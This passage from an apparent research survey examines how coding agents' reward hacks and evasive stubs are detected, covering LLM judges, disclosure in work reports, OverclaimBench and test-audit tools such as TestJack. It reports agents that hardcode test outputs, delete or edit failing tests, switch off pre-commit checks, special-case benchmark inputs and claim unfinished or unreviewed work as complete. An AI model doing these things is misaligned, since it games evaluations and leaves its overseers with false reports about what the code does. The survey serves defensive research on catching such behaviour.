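The first detector flags solutions that pass every visible test and fail at least one hidden test. Over all 154 problems, it flagged 14 solutions by the three commercial agents. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest mistakes. On the sound problems, it missed three of the five reward hacks. In two of these, Claude Code hardcoded only some of the answers and failed the visible tests as well. In the third, Gemini changed the test script, but its program was correct and passed every test.

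The second detector flags any change to the test files. It flagged that edit and Gemini's five deletions, but all six programs were correct, so none of these changes hid wrong code. Gemini seems to have deleted the scripts during cleanup.

The researchers gave the judge only the problem statement and the final solution, so it couldn't detect edits to the test scripts. It still did well because agents seldom edited them. The researchers tried seven models as judges on the 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code. On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the human reviewers on every run, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no reward hacks. On the defective problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two reward hacks. Both missed hacks were in solutions to a problem with a wrong test case. The judge didn't have that test case, so code written to satisfy it may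 have looked like an honest mistake.

Hidden tests added little to GPT-5's judgments. On the sound problems, they could not have caught any reward hack that GPT-5 missed, and they would have flagged several honest mistakes for review. When comparing the ten models, the researchers dropped hidden tests and relied mainly on GPT-5. They still suggest hidden tests as an inexpensive first filter for large studies.

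The evidence for the judge is weaker than it appears. The paper reports 12 real cases among the 308 runs, although its tables add up to 11, and only four were on sound problems. People fully reviewed only 27 problems, nearly all because a detector had flagged something, and spot-checked some of the rest. Cheating that no detector flagged would therefore probably have been counted as honest.

Contest solutions are also short, and judges do worse on larger projects. Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to judge the cheats from their impossible tasks. The judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on contest problems. On the multi-file SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one missed cheat, Claude Opus 4.1 justified its Django code as backward compatible. The judge accepted this because the code supported both the old and new setting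 names, but overlooked that the old one still took priority.

### TRACE: judges that excuse bad code

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a harder test for judges. It contains 517 transcripts of coding sessions, 249 of them benign, and covers 54 types of reward hack. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, invented the sessions, with instructions to keep each hack subtle and let it emerge gradually. It also wrote benign sessions that take careful reading to recognize as such. Three software engineers reviewed the transcripts and accepted about 81% of them.

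GPT-5.2 was the best judge, with a score of 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it compared several. It is easy to read these figures as the share of hacks found, and the paper itself does so in places. The score is in fact a macro F1. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 score for hacked transcripts and the F1 score for benign ones. A judge that cleared all 517 transcripts would score about 33%, and one that flipped a coin would score about 50%. GPT-5.2's 45% on single transcripts is below the coin-flip score, which suggests that it missed most of the hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms in that setting, but it scored even lower because it flagged so few transcripts.

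Every model did better when it could compare sessions, probably because the honest ones gave it examples of ordinary work. The models were also better at naming the type of hack when more of the sessions in the group were benign. This method should suit a team whose changes are mostly honest, since the team could give the judge five or ten changes at once.

The finding most relevant to evasive stubs is that judges tended to dismiss degenerate implementations as poor engineering, based on a manual reading of 34 transcripts for each model. In TRACE, this category covers code that works to some extent but is badly built, including code with hardcoded values. The judges still dismissed such code when Deshpande and colleagues tried a more pointed prompt.

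Some of these excuses may be fair. A long chain of `if` statements that gives the right price for every parcel is ugly, but it isn't a stub. The excuse fails when the code doesn't do what someone asked for. A judge that calls the shop's table of three prices "not scalable" has found the right lines but missed the main problem, which is that the function can't price a 3 kg parcel at all. The judge should check for missing behavior before it assesses how well the code is written.

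Judges also gave too much weight to what users and agents said in the transcripts. They often cleared work that the user had accepted, even though the user had failed to notice the hack. They did the same when the agent admitted to a weakness such as slow code. An admission matters because a disclosed gap isn't evasive, but it covers only what it mentions. For example, an agent that apologises for a slow voucher check hasn't disclosed that the check accepts every code.

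The judges that answered correctly usually quoted specific code and worked out what it would do. For example, one noted that a test would always pass because it compared two identical values. These judges also considered what a legitimate version would have looked like.

### Scores for newer judges

TRACE's judges date from January 2026. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, October 2026) tested six mostly small, cheap models on 5,021 examples from six collections, including TRACE and MALT, a set of agent runs from METR. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, classified 93.4% of all the examples correctly, but its accuracy was 82.5% on TRACE and MALT together, compared with 95.9% on the other four collections. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, flagged 35% of the benign examples across all six collections.

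These figures are accuracies, so they can't be compared directly with the macro F1 scores. But even if Gemini had been right about every MALT run, it must have classified at least about 68% of the TRACE transcripts correctly when judging them one at a time. That suggests progress since January, although the prompts also differed. The frontier models of late 2026 may do better, but *RH-Detect* didn't include them.

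### Statements of intent

A transcript sometimes contains a remark such as "I'll just return what the test expects". Judges find such remarks useful, but the remarks are a poor basis for a verdict on their own. Quan and colleagues gave two judges different parts of the same 800 examples. The scores work like those that Jiang and colleagues gave their classifiers, so 0.5 is guessing:

| What the judge read | Qwen 3.5 Flash | GPT-5 Nano |
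| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 0.977 | 0.816 |
| Everything except the agent's reasoning | 0.950 | 0.816 |
| Only the agent's reasoning | 0.645 | 0.588 |
| Excerpts that the judge had picked out first | 0.958 | 0.788 |

Most of the evidence was in what the agents did. On a larger set of examples, removing the agents' reasoning raised the score of a third, smaller judge, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849.

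Access to an agent's reasoning can also make a judge look better than it is. For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 3,632 successful hacks of command-line tasks by three frontier models. A judge's score fell from 0.97 to 0.92 when they removed the agents' reasoning. But a prompt had encouraged the agents to hack, and their reasoning often referred to it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) repeated the test. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the judge caught 82% of the hacks when given the hacking prompt and the reasoning, and 62% without the prompt, which agents in ordinary projects don't have.

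A remark about intent is therefore a good reason to look more closely at the code, but the proof has to come from the code itself. Training a model against such remarks can also make them less reliable, and the same is true of code comments.

### A pattern search followed by a judge

Reading every file and transcript in full is expensive, so some researchers use a pattern search to choose what the judge reads. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026) did this in October 2026 for ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing program from scratch. The agents could run the original program but not see its source code. They were not allowed to copy the program, use the internet or submit a wrapper around the original.

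The pipeline has three steps:

1. A search of the submitted files looks for signs of the original, such as its copyright notice, its exact file names or ready-made binary files.
2. A search of the transcript picks out commands that may have used the internet, and phrases that suggest cheating.
3. Claude Sonnet 5 reads the task, a list of the submitted files and everything the searches found, then answers "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

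The searches are deliberately broad, and the judge's prompt includes a warning that most of the findings will be false alarms. The judge must answer "no" unless it can cite a particular file, command or quotation as evidence of cheating. Kim and colleagues divided the work the same way when they checked FrogNano's runs.

One of the cheats was a clear evasive stub. The agent submitted a thin wrapper that started the original program and passed everything on to it, so the tests passed even though the agent had rebuilt nothing. Other agents downloaded the original source code and compiled it, which broke the rules but produced a working program.

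The first two steps are the weak point. Because the judge doesn't read the whole program, it will probably miss a cheat that matches none of the patterns, such as a table of stored outputs, which contains no copyright notice and needs no internet access. Salle and colleagues also don't report how accurate this judge is. They did find good agreement between a judge and a human reviewer, but that judge was checking whether agents' summaries of their own work still contained the rules.

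Those summaries, which replace the earlier record on long tasks, are another reason to be cautious about inferring intent. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, so a judge that reads the original task may see an agent break a rule that was missing from the agent's own record. Salle and colleagues couldn't establish that the omissions caused violations, because the difference they found may be due to chance.

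### What to ask a judge

Under most of these prompts, the judge decides whether the agent cheated. *EvilGenie* asks its judge whether the solution reads the test files, hardcodes outputs or recognises test cases, and Gomez's judge has much the same instructions. None of those questions is about disclosure, so a solution that handles only the sample inputs could get the same verdict whether or not it has a comment at the top disclosing that limit.

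A prompt that asks only whether the code is complete has the opposite problem, because it picks out the stubs that are easiest to recognise. For evasive stubs, a judge needs to answer more specific questions:

- Which requested behaviour is missing, and for which input does the code go wrong?
- Would someone who calls the function, reads its description or reads the agent's report find out?
- Does the code belong where it is, for example in a test or an abstract class, and can live code reach it?
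- Did the request allow a placeholder or a fallback?
- Do the tests run the real code, and did the agent change what they expect?

The difference shows in the five versions of the shipping function:

| Version | Likely answer to "Is this unfinished?" | Correct answer to the longer list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Honest stub | yes | the price rule is missing and the error says so: legitimate |
| 2. Lookup table | no, the tests pass | nearly every price is missing and nothing says so: evasive |
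| 3. Real function | perhaps, because of zone C | nothing that the shop asked for is missing |
| 4. Silent fallback | no | a failed quote looks like a real price: evasive, unless the shop wanted this |
| 5. Test double | perhaps | the table belongs in the test: legitimate |

The judge should also be allowed to answer "bug" or "uncertain". The weight-band function is an honest mistake, but a judge without the "bug" option would have to label it either honest work or a fake. The "uncertain" option lets the judge avoid guessing when the request is unclear or the agent's report is missing. Salle and colleagues' rule about evidence is also worth copying, since most changes are honest.

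Asking the judge for a failing input makes its verdict easy to check. If the judge answers that `shipping_cost(3, "A")` should return 9 but raises a `KeyError`, the shop can run that line and see whether it does.

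## Whether the agent discloses the gap

A failing input such as a 3 kg parcel exposes missing behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the agent told anyone about the gap. That can decide whether a stub is honest or evasive. Disclosure means stating a specific gap where the people who rely on the code will find it. It is separate from the quality of the work, since an agent can be candid or misleading about both good and poor programs.

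### Where an agent can state a gap

| Place | Who usually sees it | Who may miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a comment or error in the code | programmers who open or run that part | an owner who doesn't read code |
| a commit message or pull request description | reviewers | programmers who open the file a year later |
| the reason given for a skipped test | people who read the full test output | people who see only "all tests passed" |
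| the final report | whoever set the task | anyone who joins the project later |
| a reporting tool | the person assigned to handle reports | everyone else, unless that person passes it on |

The final report matters most when the owner doesn't watch the agent work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work. Agents that resume a task in a new session also depend on such reports, so a false one can mislead the next agent.

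These places have different readers, so an agent may have to state the same gap twice, for example in the report for the shop's owner and in an error message for the shop's programmers.

### One change, two reports

Suppose the shop asks for a way to download orders as CSV or PDF files, and the agent writes the `export_orders` function shown earlier, which returns an empty file for PDF. The agent runs the three export tests, which cover only CSV, and they pass. It doesn't run the shop's other tests. It could then report:

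> Order export is finished. You can download orders as CSV or PDF, and all tests pass. Let me know if you run into any problems.

Or it could report:

> CSV export works, and its three tests pass. I haven't written PDF export, so choosing PDF gives you an empty file. I ran only the export tests.

The shop can check each claim against the code and the transcript:

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
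| "download orders as CSV or PDF" | the code returns an empty file for PDF | false |
| "all tests pass" | the transcript contains a run of three tests | unsupported |
| "CSV export works" | the output of those three tests | supported for the tested cases |
| "I haven't written PDF export" | the code | true |
| "I ran only the export tests" | the commands in the transcript | true |

"All tests pass" might turn out to be correct, but the agent had no basis for it.

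*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by Zhang (2026) of Transluce, describes a model judge that checks reports in much the same way. The judge's instructions, which the forum version of the paper reproduces in full, cover "overselling", which means making work look more complete or better verified than the evidence supports. The judge collects the agent's claims, including those in commit messages and pull requests, and looks for the command or output behind each one. A claim counts as overselling only if it would mislead a reasonable user and an accurate statement would have been easy to make. In addition, either the evidence must contradict the claim, or the agent must say it verified something that it never ran or couldn't observe.

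A caveat clears an agent of evasion only if it states what the code leaves unimplemented. A general line such as "Let me know if you run into any problems" doesn't tell the user that anything is missing.

The judge counts a misleading claim even if the agent corrects it three messages later. That makes sense for measuring how often agents mislead people, but it is too strict for classifying the code, because a stub stops being evasive once everyone who relies on it has the correction.

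### How often reports mislead in real projects

Zhang applied the judge to about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and the rest from Transluce's staff. A separate judge looked for "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission, for example by deleting a failing test or switching off the checks that run before a commit. Disclosure does not excuse this behaviour, because an agent that reports skipping a required review has still skipped it.

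Zhang gives rates for severe cases, which had to meet at least one of two conditions:

- flagrant: the behaviour was blatant and persistent, or the transcript contained evidence of malicious intent
- consequential: it did serious damage, such as a destructive action that is hard to reverse, or sent unreviewed code straight to production

| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
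| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

In one case of overselling, an agent had to update a project's integration tests, which check how several components work together. It couldn't get one test to pass, so it deleted the test. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but not in its summary, where it marked the integration tests as converted with a green tick and listed 16 converted tests in the same file.

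The difference between 1.8% and 0.1% could come from the developers, their tasks or their choice of models, and the study can't separate these. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each was used in a different, non-random set of sessions.

These rates probably underestimate even the severe cases. The team designed the instructions to avoid false alarms, partly by having GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every case flagged as severe. The judge also had to treat anything unclear as not severe. In addition, the definition of a severe case leaves out many evasive stubs. For example, if the agent called the PDF export finished in a pull request that a person still had to review, and its reasoning showed no sign that it knew the export was unfinished, the judge would probably record overselling but not a severe case.

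Yang and colleagues counted every false or unsupported claim in another sample from SWE-chat and found a rate about twenty times as high. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one such claim, and 100 contained two or more. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues included errors that would seldom be severe, such as a wrong count of changed files.

Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the work achieved. The largest group, 110 claims, overstated how complete it was. One agent had to replace text boxes with a drop-down list. It updated one form, saw the project build successfully and reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still used text boxes. Another agent counted a button among "7 locations updated" with a new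 tooltip, but the file imported the tooltip and never displayed it. The sample includes only claims that users challenged, so the mix may differ among unchallenged ones.

A model can find many of these claims if its instructions describe what to look for. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks reported observations, sources of evidence, completeness and technical explanations. They compared it with the same model given the same reports and transcripts but asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims, the detector had 91% precision and 87% recall, compared with 79% and 60% for the model without the detailed instructions. Only the detector caught an agent's claim to have built a list with infinite scrolling when the code had a "Load more" button.

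Real use may be harder for the detector, because the test left out claims the annotators couldn't settle from the records. The kinds of error the detector looks for also came from the same collection of sessions as the test.

### Reviews that skipped files

OverclaimBench measures disclosure on tasks where a program can determine exactly what the agent left out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. Each agent normally did each of the five tasks 20 times. All the files fitted into every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

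The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line that appeared only in that file had reached the agent. A model judge then compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files. The researchers had also planted defects in the files and checked whether the agents reported them:

| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
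| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

In about two thirds of the runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and in about four out of five of those it didn't disclose this. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In a further experiment with six of the models, agents opened more files when they were required to delegate parts of the review to other agents. But every model still failed to disclose the gap in at least 83% of its incomplete reviews.

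OverclaimBench tests how agents review files. An unread file differs from a stub because it leaves no unfinished function behind and causes no test to fail. Smyth and colleagues also designed the tasks to make thorough work tedious, since simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore don't measure how often an agent conceals an empty PDF export, but they do show that agents often fail to report gaps that are plain from their own records, even when asked about scope.

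Training may be part of the reason. A grader that sees only the final report may score a claim of a full review above an admitted gap, so that training penalises disclosure. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. They tested neither explanation. OpenAI had earlier blamed false claims by its model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks with a reward for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews. That training may have helped with impossible tasks without carrying over to long but feasible ones.

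An agent can disclose only the gaps it recognises. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) asked coding agents whether implementations were correct, and they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agents also tended to call a request done once their own tests passed, even if those tests missed a mistake. An honest report from such an agent would still omit many faults.

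### A tool for reporting faulty tests

Gomez tested whether agents cheat less when they have somewhere to report a problem. The experiment used the nine *EvilGenie* contest problems with defective checkers, which can reject a correct solution. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each of four conditions: with a reporting tool, with a written policy against reward hacking, with both, and with neither. This gave 360 runs per condition.

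The tool was a function that sent a report to a human reviewer. The agent had to name the type of problem, assess it, list what it had tried and recommend what the reviewer should do. It then received a fixed acknowledgment, which didn't indicate whether the complaint was justified, and it could still submit a solution. Hacking means hardcoding an answer or changing a test file, as in Gomez's results described earlier:

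| Condition | Runs with hacking | Hardcoding | Test files changed | Runs with a report | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 23.6% | 50 | 35 | no tool | 50.6% |
| Tool only | 15.0% | 32 | 22 | 16.4% | 53.6% |
| Policy only | 9.7% | 12 | 23 | no tool | 53.1% |
| Both | 5.3% | 4 | 15 | 26.4% | 52.5% |

The original checkers were faulty, so separate programs checked which problems the agents had really solved. The differences in that column are small enough to be due to chance. Gomez also tested a short instruction against reward hacking, without the tool or the policy document, and agents hacked in 16.9% of those runs.

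Hardcoding fell by 92% between the first and last rows, and changes to test files fell by 57%. The drop in hardcoding matters more for evasive stubs, because most of the agents that changed a test file had written correct code. The policy alone accounts for much of the drop in hardcoding.

With both measures, six of the eight models stopped hacking. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for all 19 remaining cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked slightly more with only the tool or only the policy than with neither, though the difference was two or three runs out of 45 and may be due to chance.

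Agents could always have mentioned a faulty checker in their submitted solution, but they seldom did. Across all 1,800 runs, including those with the short instruction, they raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of runs and in the submitted answer in 12%. Agents changed a test file in 95 runs under the four main conditions and disclosed the change in three of them. When agents did use the tool, 153 of their 154 reports identified the actual defect, and they also hacked in only two of those runs.

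The main weakness is that the study used only nine problems, all from one collection of programming contests. Without the tool or the policy, the hacking rate ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another. Gomez estimates that the 360 runs per condition carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. In the main analysis, the odds of hacking (hacked runs divided by the others) were about nine times lower with both measures than with neither. A more cautious analysis gave a ratio of 5.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 14.6. It is therefore fairly certain that the two measures together reduce hacking on problems like these, but uncertain by how much.

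The experiment also can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the advice that came with it. Agents were told in the prompt that reporting is "always preferable to gaming the tests", and those with both measures also read that reporting a task doesn't count as failing it. The tool might have less effect without this advice. Gomez also chose models that hacked in at least 8% of runs without help, so the gain would be smaller for models that rarely hack.

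### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to make disclosure part of training. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model first gives its normal answer and is then prompted for a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for the admission.

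OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. If it had done so in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of the violations.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honesty might pay even if the model can fool the judge. In their example, a model faces a hard programming task. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance, so the model hacks. Now suppose that a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time. If h is the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission, and d the chance that it accepts a false denial, honesty pays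 when

h > d

They expect h to be high, because a model that cheated can point to the evidence. For the shop's lookup table, it could quote the line with the three prices.

An experiment with a weak judge supports this. The model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length, which fooled the judge more often as training went on. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure. A wrong word count is easy to admit and verify, though, so the result may not extend to a large program with a hidden fallback.

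*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the argument probably holds today but doubts it will for long. A model may become good at predicting which denials a judge will believe, and checking a false "this is fine" is as hard as checking the work itself. In the shop example, d would stay low for the lookup table, because a single 3 kg parcel exposes it, but could be much higher for a fallback that runs only when the price service fails.

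Confessions share two limits with ordinary reports. They mostly fail when the model is confused or doesn't realise it made a mistake, so they won't reveal a gap the agent overlooked. They also don't change the main answer. An agent could still tell the shop that PDF export works and admit the truth only when asked to confess, which helps only if the confession reaches the shop. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept, and newer models have since replaced the one it tested.

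### Whether disclosure rewards giving up

One objection is that giving an agent an accepted way to report problems may lead it to stop trying as soon as a task gets difficult. The team would then get disclosed stubs instead of working features.

Gomez's results give some evidence against this. The share of problems solved didn't fall when agents had the tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it most, filing a report in 24 of its 45 runs with both measures. It solved 24 problems with both measures and 25 with neither. In 10 of the 24 runs with a report, it also submitted a correct solution. On the two problems where Gomez compared run lengths, its runs with a report were longer than its typical runs without one, which suggests that it wasn't giving up.

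But the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more, so a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed. A more serious limit is that Gomez offered the tool only on problems with defective checkers, so there was usually something real to report. The tool's description lists a lack of ability as a valid reason for a report, and an agent could use that to avoid a task that is merely hard. ImpossibleBench also leaves open whether agents would misuse its option to stop, because the option's benefits came from tasks where stopping was the right choice.

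In OverclaimBench, agents that admitted skipping files missed 77% of the planted defects, more than any other group. This isn't good evidence for the objection that candour makes agents careless, because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find.

Whether an agent learns to give up would depend on how much the admission earns. Suppose a finished feature earns 1 in training and an honest admission earns a. An agent that gives up immediately gets a. One that tries first succeeds with probability p and can still admit failure otherwise, so it expects

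p + (1 − p)a

If success earns 1 and admitting failure earns a, an agent with probability p of success gains p(1 − a) more on average by trying than by giving up and admitting it. With a 30% chance of success, that is 0.24 if an admission earns 0.2, but only 0.03 if it earns 0.9. If anything discourages long attempts, such as a time limit, a reward of 0.9 could easily teach the agent to give up. Confession training avoids this problem by rewarding honesty separately, so a model that did the work and accurately reports it can earn that reward too.

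An agent that has tried and failed can also submit a fake. If the fake passes with probability q, admitting failure earns a higher expected reward only when a is greater than q. The shop's lookup table passes all three visible tests, so q is 1, and the fake earns more than any admission rewarded less than finished work. A reward for disclosure that is small enough to keep agents trying to finish the work is therefore effective only if the tests catch most fakes.

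## Repairing benchmarks and training environments

Benchmark authors usually choose their tests before any agent attempts the task, then count every submission that passes as a success, even a stub that implements only the tested behaviour.

Yao and colleagues describe the problem with three sets of behaviour. T is what the tests check, P is what the request requires, and G is what the reference solution does. In a well-made task,

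T ⊆ P ⊆ G

The tests check only what the request requires, while the reference solution does all of that plus some things the request left open. A stub can pass if all it lacks is behavior that the reference solution includes but the tests don't check. For example, the reference solution for the shop's shipping function sets a price for a 3 kg parcel, but the tests don't check that price.

Evaluators can change the tests, the agent's access, the task or the scoring:

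| What changes | Example in the shop | What it stops | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tests | add a 3 kg parcel | the lookup table | a fallback that runs only when the price service fails |
| The agent's access | make the test files read-only | edits to the tests | an empty PDF export |
| The task | correct a test that expects 10 instead of 9 | a special case written to satisfy the wrong test | any fake on a sound task |
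| The scoring | deduct points for a false report | a reward for calling the empty PDF export finished | a fake that nobody detects |

### TestJack: new tests for each submission

Yao and colleagues' auditor, TestJack, writes its tests after seeing a submission. It works in five steps:

1. An auditing agent sets up three copies of the project: one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one with neither. An official test that passes on the third copy says nothing about the submission.
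2. The agent splits the request into separate requirements. For each one, it notes whether the official tests cover it and whether the submission implements it.
3. It looks for likely gaps, using the seven detectors described earlier, a list of new code that the tests never run, and mutation testing.
4. It writes a test for each suspected gap and keeps the test only if the reference solution passes and the submission fails.
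5. A second agent compares each remaining test with the request and rejects any that demand something the request doesn't. One valid test that the submission fails is enough to refute it.

In the Navidrome task, where the agent never created the database column for album artwork, the official test ran only 6.7% of the lines the agent had added. TestJack's new test ran the program's database set-up on a temporary database and checked for the column. The reference solution passed, and the agent's submission failed.

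The fourth and fifth steps guard against different mistakes. A test based only on the request might require a wrong answer, which the reference solution would expose. A test based only on the reference solution might require one of that solution's arbitrary choices. In a task for Updo, a monitoring tool, the program had to announce a website's recovery after two successful checks. The reference solution reset its success counter to 0 before the announcement, while the counter was still at 2 in all seven submissions, and the request allowed either value.

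Yao and colleagues also have a rule for requirements that the request only implies. If more than half of the models with passing submissions skip such a requirement, TestJack classifies the request as unclear. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in one benchmark, DeepSWE, had unclear requests. The rule could wrongly attribute a common stub to an unclear request. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, test-based rewards give no credit for untested behaviour, so many models may skip a requirement even when the request clearly implies it.

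### One in three passing submissions refuted

TestJack audited 4,487 submissions that had passed their benchmark's own tests and refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%). The solved rate for all 8,862 submissions, including those that had already failed, fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Passing submissions | Refuted | Solved rate before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5%, 74.4% |
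| SkillsBench | 13 | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7%, 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4%, 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7%, 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 2 | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4%, 16.5% |

DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the refuted submissions, so the overall figure mostly describes that benchmark. Its tests were written by hand to avoid the weak tests that other benchmarks inherit from old projects. The highest rate, for SWE-Marathon, comes from only two tasks. The benchmarks also aren't directly comparable, because the submissions to SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro all came from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while those to DeepSWE came from several.

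The 34.4% includes honest omissions and ordinary bugs, and the paper doesn't report what share were hacks. Honest mistakes alone could produce a rate this high. TestJack's instructions suggest that a task typically has 15 to 60 requirements. If an agent had a 98% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements, it would meet all of them only 67% of the time, and a perfect auditor would refute the other 33%.

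In the httpx cookie-store task described earlier, TestJack refuted 24 of 42 passing submissions. Two of the faults illustrate such slips, and neither looks like a stub. In nine of the refuted submissions, the store worked when a program supplied it while setting up its connection but crashed when the program supplied it for a single request. Another submission copied cookies from an older type of store and lost the setting that restricts some of them to secure connections.

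The audit can lower a score but never raise it, since TestJack doesn't re-examine submissions that failed because of an unfair test. It also misses any requirement that the reference solution fails to meet, because TestJack discards new tests that the reference solution fails.

### SWE-ABS and a cheaper audit

A cheaper variant of TestJack avoids auditing every submission separately. An agent first writes extra tests for the whole task without seeing any submissions. TestJack then audits up to three randomly chosen submissions per task and runs any new tests on all the others. For the cookie store, these initial tests refuted 11 submissions. Audits of three more produced four tests that refuted another 13.

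SWE-ABS, an earlier system, strengthens a task's tests only once, before it has seen any submissions. It generates tests to cover more of the code, then adds tests that reject deliberately damaged versions of the reference solution. Yao and colleagues compared the methods on 2,931 passing submissions from DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, using their full audit as the standard:

| Method | Refuted | Recall | Precision |
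| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-ABS | 8.5% | 9.9% | 50.4% |
| Cheaper TestJack, first stage only | 11.8% | 13.4% | 49.3% |
| Cheaper TestJack, both stages | 63.6% | 72.4% | 49.2% |

The cheaper version of TestJack cost about $4,000, 85% less than the full audit, but the full audit didn't confirm about half of the cheaper version's refutations. Yao and colleagues mainly blame unclear requests, because the cheaper version applies a test to every submission without judging each failure again. Some of the unconfirmed refutations may still be correct, since the full audit can miss faults. The 49.2% therefore measures agreement between two versions of TestJack, and the comparison probably favours TestJack over SWE-ABS. The cheaper version looks better suited to choosing submissions for a full audit than to correcting a published score.

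Both SWE-ABS and the first stage of the cheaper TestJack found few of the faults, probably because it is hard to predict how code will go wrong before seeing it. Faults in an evasive stub are especially hard to predict, because its author may have fitted it to the existing tests.

### KernelBench-Verified: the same shapes with different numbers

For some programs, evaluators can change the test inputs and use the reference solution to calculate the new answers. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The original KernelBench has 250 problems and rewards kernels that give correct results faster than PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Its test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1.

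One problem is to implement ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the dimensions used in the test. If so, it returned the input unchanged, which is correct when no number is negative. Otherwise, it ran a real ReLU. The kernel appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch because it skipped the computation on the test input.

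Zhang and colleagues added tests with each input multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative numbers exposed the ReLU shortcut. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of seven models produced a kernel that passed the original test but failed a new one. Not all of these kernels were shortcuts. One used a variance formula that loses accuracy with larger numbers, a well-known programming mistake.

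The researchers kept the input dimensions fixed because fast kernels often legitimately depend on them. A loop written for exactly 64 channels can run faster than one that handles any number of channels. Hardcoding 64 is part of the optimisation in that case, whereas assuming that every input value is positive makes the function wrong.

The researchers also had to repair the task. In three problems, the requested steps always cancel out to zero, so a function that only returns zeros looks like a stub but is complete and correct for every possible input. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros, recording speedups of up to 235 times. The researchers removed the problems because such problems can't measure skill at writing kernels.

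Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged the 453 kernels that passed the new tests and still beat PyTorch. Both judges flagged six. The researchers reviewed the six manually and classified four as real hacks and two as legitimate uses of fixed dimensions.

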